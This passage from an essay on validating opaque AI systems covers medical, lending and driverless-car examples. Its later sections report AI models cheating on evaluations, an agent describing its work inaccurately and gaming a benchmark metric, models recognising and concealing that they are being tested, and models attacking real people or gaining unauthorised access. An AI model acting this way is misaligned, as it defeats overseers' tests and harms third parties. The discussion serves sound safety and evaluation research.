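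A more serious difference between drugs and opaque networks is that a good trial result carries over to other hospitals less safely for a network. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, and the bodies that absorb it are fairly similar. A network's reading of a scan may depend on the make of the scanner or on how staff position the patient, and nobody can tell in advance which of these matter.

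London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a preference for accurate black boxes may be one too, because patients benefit only if doctors interpret the outputs well. But London wants trials to measure what happens to patients, and such a trial should reveal whether doctors are misusing an accurate black box.

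### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert has a justified belief despite being unable to describe how they recognised the bird.

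Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI. If a reliable system calculates a dose of chemotherapy, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation. A reliable system is one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. To establish that a system is reliable, they use four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

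- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation).
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers find out whether a result depends on the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** methods that have worked well count in a system's favour, and methods that have failed count against it.
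- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't replace these indicators. If a second program produces a heat map of which inputs most affected the first program's output, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program. A third program that explained the second would need the same justification.

Buijsman replies that this regress can stop, since some explanations correctly describe at least part of what a model does. For example, an officer can confirm a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the altered application. This answers the regress argument, but it also partly supports the reliabilists, since the officer trusts the explanation because it passed a test.

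Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to explanation than their argument suggests. They add transparency to their list of indicators, and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. That is hard to reconcile with their main claim that trust in an algorithm does not require transparency.

### A face score that tests well

The indicators matter most when they disagree. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's result on a standard measure of performance was 0.954. This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random photo from the "criminal" group than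 to a random photo from the other group. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, which is not strictly the same thing.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48%. This is evidence that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos rather than memorising them.

Durán still rejects the score, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network has no connection to established research on these. In the 2025 version of the theory, reliability has three parts: technical performance, a basis in scientific knowledge and expertise, and acceptance after debate and replication by the relevant communities. The face score does well on the first but fails on the second. Rejecting it on this ground requires knowing that it uses only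 faces, but not how the network works inside.

London distrusts theory because trials have so often refuted it, whereas Durán's computational reliabilism lets accepted theory overrule a good test result. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the test here was weak. The labels record whom the authorities caught, not who broke the law. If the two groups' photos came from different sources, the network may also have learned to tell the sources apart. Durán also accepts that a system without a basis in theory can earn trust later, for example if it proposes a drug and clinical trials then show that the drug works.

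If the face score somehow passed equally strong tests, Durán's scientific objection would be much weaker. It would still be wrong to treat someone as a criminal because of their face, but that is a moral objection, and showing that the score is accurate would not answer it.

### Other purposes of interpretability

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) starts with people's reasons for wanting interpretable systems. Interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as preventing discrimination, and Krishnan argues that people who treat it as the goal overlook other ways to achieve that end. Buijsman goes through these reasons one by one.

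The first is justification, for which Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, relies on reliabilism. Buijsman answers that the officer can't tell from a good overall record whether to trust the model about an unusual applicant. The bank could leave unusual applications to its officers without needing an explanation of the model, but it would then lose the model's correct outputs on those applications.

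To prevent discrimination, Krishnan recommends examining the training data and comparing outcomes between groups. Buijsman largely agrees but doubts that these measures will catch every problem in practice. They are also limited to groups. They could show an employer that a hiring system disadvantages Black women, but not whether it rejected April because she is a Black woman.

People also want explanations when they have to combine a system's output with other evidence. Krishnan suggests finding out which features the system and the person each rely on. If they rely on different ones, their agreement is stronger evidence, for the same reason that independent errors made agreement so informative in the loan figures. Buijsman finds this less helpful when the person and the system disagree. Two doctors who reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms ask each other for reasons, and a list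 of the symptoms they considered would not settle the disagreement. Past disagreements can show whether the person or the system is usually right, which is enough for a general policy of deferring to one of them but not for telling whether a particular case is an exception.

Krishnan allows that some purposes may require interpretability, such as using AI to discover causes in science or winning the public's trust. Buijsman adds contesting decisions, holding people accountable and finding faults in a model. Contesting a decision may not require an explanation, however. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that a justification of the decision serves this purpose better. But validation alone doesn't give the applicant a justification they can use, because a record of 95% contains no reasons for the decision that they could dispute.

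### Validation step by step

A claim that a model is "95% accurate" could be based on a test on a developer's laptop or a trial with thousands of people. How much an overseer can conclude from the claim depends on which validation steps the testers have completed.

Validation should begin with a written statement of what the system is for and which errors are acceptable. If a repaid loan earns a bank €1,000 and a default costs it €5,000, the bank gains on average only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 5/6, or about 83%. A threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if a default cost about as much as a repaid loan earned. Setting limits on errors in advance also stops anyone from changing them after a disappointing result.

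Unless the task is clear, people may use a correct prediction for the wrong purpose. Durán points out that the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was statistically accurate. But doctors had assumed that it compared patients who received the same care, when those with asthma had received more. A hospital that states the task can allow staff to use the model to plan extra care and forbid them to use it to decide whom to send home.

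The next step is to test the model on cases it has not seen. A network can memorise its training data, so a good result on that data proves very little. A test on unseen applications rules out pure memorisation and lets the bank compare the model with its current scorecard. Management can then drop the model if it does worse, or justify further testing if it does better. However, the test applications still come from the same bank and share its peculiarities.

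Testing at another site shows whether the result depends on those peculiarities. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, though journalists found that IBM had exaggerated what it could do. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. This mismatch is a good reason for a hospital in Copenhagen not to rely on results from New York, although it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors may have been wrong or had different treatments available. Overseers can use tests like these to decide where to use a system.

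All of this can be done with old records. In a prospective trial, researchers use the system on new cases and follow what happens. The bank could randomly divide its new applications between officers who see the model's score and officers who don't, then compare how many loans each group approves and how many of those borrowers default. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference is due to something else, such as easier applications or a stronger economy. Because the trial measures the officers' final decisions, its results include the effects of ignoring accurate scores and following inaccurate ones. Management needs this evidence to decide whether to adopt the model. It also meets Buijsman's complaint that a system's own accuracy is weak evidence of how well people decide with it.

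After that, someone has to keep checking. Smart and colleagues warn that people who trust a model because it has been reliable must be especially alert to drift, which is a change in the cases the model receives. If 90% of borrowers with scores around 0.9 used to repay and only 82% of recent ones do, management can raise the threshold, restrict the model to small loans or switch it off, all without knowing the cause. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank should also watch for earlier signs, such as a growing number of applicants unlike those in the training data.

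These steps help management more than they help the officer who reviews individual rejections. The officer gets an error rate to start from, and perhaps a list of the kinds of application the model handles badly.

### The Swedish mammography trial

One of the largest prospective trials of medical AI tested it in breast-cancer screening and randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to two groups. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

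In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first scored how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. The results were:

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
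|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Cancers found between screenings** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The share in the last row is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the table for that group. It was clearly higher with AI, and false alarms were no more common. In the interim results, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

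Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter because they include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The trial was mainly designed to test whether the new procedure was much worse. The researchers had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, and the data make an increase that large unlikely.

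Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the new procedure finds more cancers with less work, but much weaker evidence that it prevents serious illness.

The trial validates radiologists working with this system under this division of labour. The AI never decided on its own whether to call a woman back, so the result doesn't justify letting it do so. The trial also can't show whether the improvement came from the marks on the images, from the risk scores, or from the way the scores were used to divide up the reading. The validation didn't require anyone to explain the network, though the marks did give the radiologists something to check, much as the highlighted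 routes did in the maze experiments.

Reliabilists can take such results into account. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity as one more indicator of reliability, this time for the people and the AI as a team. A team is complementary if it does better than either the people or the AI alone. The Swedish trial established only that the team did better than the people alone, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. Its design fits the conclusion of a recent review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

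### From believing an output to acting on it

A system's reliability may justify a doctor in believing its diagnosis without justifying what the doctor then does to the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief, but argue that when a system's use has moral consequences, its outputs also need a moral "wrapper" of robust human processes.

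Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability alone does not justify action. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the data could support either choice.

The disagreement is easy to express in numbers. If p is the baby's risk of infection, treating at once is better when

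p × (harm of waiting if there is an infection) > (1 − p) × (harm of treating if there is none).

A doctor who thinks the harm of waiting is nine times as great as the harm of treating unnecessarily should treat whenever the risk is above 10%. One who thinks it is three times as great should treat only above 25%. If the algorithm puts the risk at 20%, the two doctors should act differently even though they both believe it. Validation can show that the 20% is accurate, but neither validation nor an explanation of the network can establish how bad each outcome is. As Durán and Jongsma say, the missing step is deliberation among doctors and with patients or their families, which an opaque algorithm does not prevent.

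This is a good reply when the moral question is what to do about a fact, but not when the wrong lies in how the system reached its output. A judge can deliberate carefully about a risk score without finding out that the defendant's race raised it.

A bolder reply is that good outcomes do justify the action. Buijsman suggests that London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma all implicitly rely on something like John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a single verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. A loan rejection by a well-validated model might be justified in the same way, even when it is a mistake. But courts also let defendants answer the case against them, and many people would think defendants were owed that chance even if it never changed a verdict.

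### Regulating by validation

In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that the law should rely more on testing, because explanations of complex models are often unreliable and can even make people trust bad advice. They propose that regulators require validation before and after a system's release, and that independent bodies evaluate high-risk systems. Public money would pay for shared test data and computing so that small companies could afford the tests. Developers might also face strict liability, which would give them a reason to test thoroughly because they would have to pay for harm their systems cause even if they were not careless.

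The proposal sorts systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. An explainable system that is not yet valid, like the new bank's untested scorecard, could run in a regulatory sandbox, where developers test it under supervision and lighter rules. Valid but opaque systems would be acceptable with safeguards such as audits and human oversight. Regulators might ban some systems that are neither valid nor explainable. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would still require developers to invest in explanations where the costs are reasonable and the benefits significant, so that validation doesn't become an excuse for opacity.

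Their validation tests more than accuracy, since it also has a "normative" part that covers fairness and compliance with the law. That makes the proposal more attractive but also less of an alternative to explanation. A regulator can compare error rates for different groups without looking inside the model, but if the law forbids a bank from basing decisions on a certain reason, the regulator has to find out whether the model uses it.

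A regulator would also have to decide what it was certifying. The Swedish trial validated one system for one task, used by radiologists who followed a particular procedure, whereas under the four categories a system is simply valid or not. London's comparison with drugs helps here, because a drug's licence names the conditions doctors may prescribe it for. A certificate for an AI system could likewise name the task, the population and the people who have to be involved.

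## What can validation miss?

Validation uses a limited number of tests, so a system may pass them all by luck if its failures are rare enough. If the tests differ from real use in an important way, passing them proves little, however many there are.

### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a hospital wants to use an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and needs to know how often it recommends a lethal one. The hospital runs the system on the records of n past patients and finds no lethal recommendations. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

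(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one lethal recommendation turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 cases.

Cases that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 30,000 records come from 3,000 patients who each had ten treatments, they may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent cases. Updating the system also weakens the evidence, because the existing results come from tests of the old version.

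The bound is much looser for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 test cases contributes only 100. If none of the 10,000 fails, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but the rate in that group could be as high as 3%. Random sampling would take 3 million cases to bring the group's bound down to one in 10,000. The hospital could instead collect 30,000 cases from the group, but only if it knew which group to worry about. It would probably think of children and patients with kidney disease, but it might not think of patients whose weight a nurse had entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

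The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, researchers at RAND, a research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A fleet with a true death rate a fifth of the human one would still have a 45% chance of failing the test because of at least one death along the way.

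Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with the better fleet. A count that averages 44 typically varies by about √44, or 6.6, so a gap of 11 is only just big enough to rule out luck. The paper objects that this method relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy matters a lot with two or three deaths, but much less with 44.

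*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND report behind these figures, concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. Companies have since collected many of the miles by carrying passengers. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even with no deaths, that would have shown only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate. The total has grown since, but 275 million miles are enough only if none involved a death, and it isn't always clear which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died.

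Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. According to RAND, there were 78 injuries per 100 million miles in the United States in 2015, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show a lower rate. Waymo's own analysis of its 127 million miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people in the cities where they operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a rare fault could cause only a few crashes, most of them fatal. It is weaker still about roads unlike those the cars have driven on, such as icy ones.

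### Changed conditions and shortcuts

The 3/n bound assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use. The best-known examples of tests where this assumption failed come from medicine and are several years old. They involved much simpler models than today's, but the same faults still occur.

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it 76–83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%. At its alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

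Changed conditions may not account for the whole drop, because Epic's developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Another 2021 study is a clearer example of changed conditions. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts from the same model rose by 43% at 24 hospitals, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Nobody needed an explanation of the model to discover either problem. A test at another hospital exposed the low accuracy, and counting alerts showed that something had changed. An explanation might have helped Epic repair the model, but the hospitals could decide without one whether to keep using it.

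Testing at another site doesn't always work, though. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources as their training data, but did much worse on images from other hospitals. The images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different collections, so a network could do well by recognising the collection. Heat maps highlighted the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to mark left and right. Features like these are called shortcuts because they predict the right answer in the data but have nothing to do with the disease.

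DeGrave and colleagues pointed out that another hospital's data may contain the same shortcut. For example, if very ill patients everywhere are X-rayed lying in bed, a network that detects the position will do well at every hospital. It will still fail on infected patients who can stand. A test can only expose this if it separates the disease from the position, and researchers will only design such a test if they suspect that the network relies on position.

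In this case, testing showed that something was wrong, the heat maps suggested what it was, and the researchers knew from radiology that the letters were not a sign of disease. Heat maps are unreliable evidence of what a network uses, but here they only had to raise a suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues also altered the images to see what changed the networks' outputs. Someone who knew where the images came from could have suspected a shortcut before training began.

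Language models also take shortcuts, sometimes more inventive ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its tests of what models can do and found some in every one (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the task or in the computer environment around it. The score is then too high, and a developer who relies on it may give the model work that it can't do, or that it will do by forbidden means.

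### Misleading records and wrong targets

A test compares outputs with recorded outcomes, so it can't reveal a mistake that the records share. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Testing the model on more patients from those hospitals would have confirmed the pattern.

Caruana and colleagues, who made the case famous in 2015, explained how researchers found the problem in the 1990s. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but a separate program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors saw at once that acting on this rule would be dangerous. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients, partly because the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and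 colleagues trained a readable model about as accurate as the best alternatives. It contained the asthma pattern and similar ones for chest pain and heart disease, each of which they could remove by hand.

The asthma case is the best historical argument for explanation. A readable model exposed the fault, though only to people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk would have exposed it too, but some of them might have died.

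An AI agent writes some of the records of its own work, so those records can mislead testers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader flagged a few of the model's solutions, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, based on what the model had written about them. But the model's descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the difference mattered. Comparing the two exposed this without anyone looking inside the model.

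Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's treatment, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But treatment for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than treatment for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, among patients whose scores qualified them automatically for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in this group from 18% to 47%.

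The researchers exposed this fault with a better test, comparing the scores with how ill the patients were instead of with what their care cost. They had to know enough about American health care to realise that costs and illness differ. An explanation of one patient's score would probably have listed past treatments and bills, which look like good signs of need. Knowing what the developers had trained the model to predict would have been more useful.

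One task in a recent coding benchmark had a similar weakness. It asked an AI agent to speed up a program but measured only the time spent in one function. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside that function, which improves the score without necessarily making the program faster.

### Systems that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) calls this ability evaluation awareness.

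AI models now very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as intended. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) describes research that found the same ability to recognise tests in two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

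Models don't always disclose that they suspect they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the AI policy institute IAPS, cites a UK AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model had identified fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness more often.

This undermines the inference from test to use because the tests may no longer be a sample of the behaviour that matters. Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure, and suppose the worry is that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The tests it recognised then provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise, so n is the number it did not recognise:

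| Share of tests recognised | Tests not recognised | Upper bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| **80%** | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| **99%** | 100 | 3% |
| **100%** | 0 | none |

If the model recognises every test, a million more tests of the same kind would not help. Even the figures in the middle rows are optimistic, since the tests the model did not recognise may differ from real use in other ways.

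However, recognising a test may not change what a model does. To test this, peralice added one line to a task's instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments, and calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

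*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its behaviour. Also telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was true and worsened them if it was false. The models with the largest gaps also most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

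The two results are fairly consistent, because the line that peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model's belief about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested. So a tester can't assume that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour and subtract a safety margin, because the direction of the error is uncertain as well as its size.

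Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

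That advice is sensible because models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real is dangerous if it often mistakes real consequences for simulated ones.

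Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in comparisons after the UK incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict good results, so the results can't show which is right.

Anthropic has become less confident in its own assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

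None of this applies to the bank's loan model, which can't distinguish a test from a real application. Every application, old or new, is 20 numbers, and the model does the same calculation on all of them.

### Are inputs and outputs enough for an audit?

An auditor with "black-box access" can send a system inputs and look at its outputs, but can't see or change anything inside it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this isn't enough. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are relevant, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

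Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon. The refusal might come from the language model itself or from a separate filter that screens requests. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell which. The difference matters a great deal if the filter has gaps or if someone can run the model without it.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. "White-box access" lets them inspect the weights and the numbers the network calculates from them, and train the model further. "Outside-the-box access" gives them information about how developers built and tested the system, including the training data. With that information, an auditor could have learned that the health score predicted costs, or that the X-rays of infected patients came from a separate collection.

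Much of the benefit of white-box access comes from far better tests, which auditors can run without understanding the network. An auditor can use gradients, for example, to find which small change to an input would make the output worse, make that change, and repeat. This can find a failure that would turn up only once in a billion random inputs, even if the auditor never learns why it happens. An auditor can also train a model briefly on a dangerous task to see whether it has an ability that it never showed in ordinary tests.

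Companies have resisted this kind of access. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021 Google told the EU there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input–output auditing. Google had a point if access means only reading the code or the weights, since a loan officer can learn nothing from reading 12,100 weights. But Google's argument is a poor one against letting auditors run experiments on a system's internals. To address the worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run any analysis they like without being able to copy the weights.

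A better reply is that more varied testing and monitoring can close much of the gap without access to a system's internals. Volkswagen's software came to light this way, when researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. The faults in the sepsis model and the health score were also found without white-box access. Real use supplies far more cases than any test. The hospital could first have a pharmacist check each dose the system suggests before it is given. After 30,000 checked doses, the hospital would have its bound under real conditions, and the pharmacist would have caught most or all lethal doses before they reached a patient.

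When a model can recognise tests, developers can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the difference between the two directly, so that it can judge how far its test results generalise.

Monitoring has to detect failures, preferably before they do harm. After the first three incidents with Claude, Anthropic found that its search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed a set from tests with internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. By then the fourth incident was at least six months old.

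Agents can also do damage in seconds, so developers often use another AI system to monitor them, partly by reading their written reasoning. This monitoring works less well if the reasoning leaves out what matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. Even Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, who want the law to rely more on validation, call for research into how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that keep changing.

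So the reply is convincing for the loan model, whose mistakes are frequent, mostly reversible and visible in repayment records. It is much weaker for an agent that might fail once, disastrously, in a situation it recognises as real rather than a test.

### What looking inside can add

Testing is least useful when two accounts of a system predict the same test results. "The model is safe" and "the model is safe when it thinks someone is testing it" both predict that the model will pass, so even a thousand passes leave the odds between them unchanged. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need an experiment for which they predict different results. Researchers can try to build a test that the model can't recognise, but this gets harder as models improve.

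Researchers can instead try to find the internal activity that represents "this is a test", weaken it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. The experiment requires only a little understanding of the network, but input–output testing cannot replace it if the model recognises every test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues on similar grounds that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals.

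Researchers who find internal activity also need to measure how much it affects behaviour. Anthropic's internal readouts for Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust the audit's other results. The readouts can also be wrong, so researchers have to test them as they would any other explanation.

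Knowing how a network works can also help testers decide what to test. Suppose one record in 20,000 mistakenly gives a patient's weight in pounds. A test on 10,000 patients then has a 61% chance of containing no such record. Testers who know that the dosing network multiplies the dose by the recorded weight, and never compares the weight with the patient's height, can write a hundred records with this mistake and test the network on them. The tests still show how bad the resulting doses are, but nobody would have thought to run them without some idea of how the network works.

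Design can rule out some failures, which no number of clean trials can do. The hospital could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's height and weight. A pharmacist who reads those lines can see that no higher dose will get through, whatever the network recommends, as long as the recorded height and weight are correct.

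## Can a decision be explained when the system behind it cannot?

Even if flawless validation showed that the bank's loan model was as accurate and fair as a model can be, the bank might still owe a rejected applicant a reason. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) describes a hypothetical system called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. No team of people or other algorithm selects better candidates. Rejected applicants can ask for a new decision made without AI, the government takes responsibility for GOV-1's mistakes, and the public trusts it. But nobody can tell how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who hopes to work for the government doesn't know whether to study for higher grades or spend a year abroad. More testing would not help this student, because the complaint is not about errors.

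### Why a reliable process might still owe people reasons

Vaassen holds that to explain a decision is to say what caused it, and that anyone who knows the cause also knows what to change to get a different result. People who don't know the cause can't plan for some of the decisions that matter most in their lives, which undermines their autonomy. They are also less responsible for what happens to them. For example, it would be unfair to blame a student for acquiring the wrong qualifications if she couldn't find out which ones counted.

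This argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network's inner workings. Applicants need to know patterns that hold for most people, for instance that hardly anyone gets a government job without a degree. The government could look for such patterns by changing questionnaire answers and seeing how GOV-1 responds, then publish a guide. The guide would have to offer several routes, because a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. But even a good guide would not tell a rejected applicant what went wrong in their own case.

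Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this right on a broader interest in "informed self-advocacy". This includes having a say in the rules, being able to plan so as to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge against him or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh argues that the interest is strong enough to support a right wherever people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Many people can't do without credit, so the argument covers banks as well as courts.

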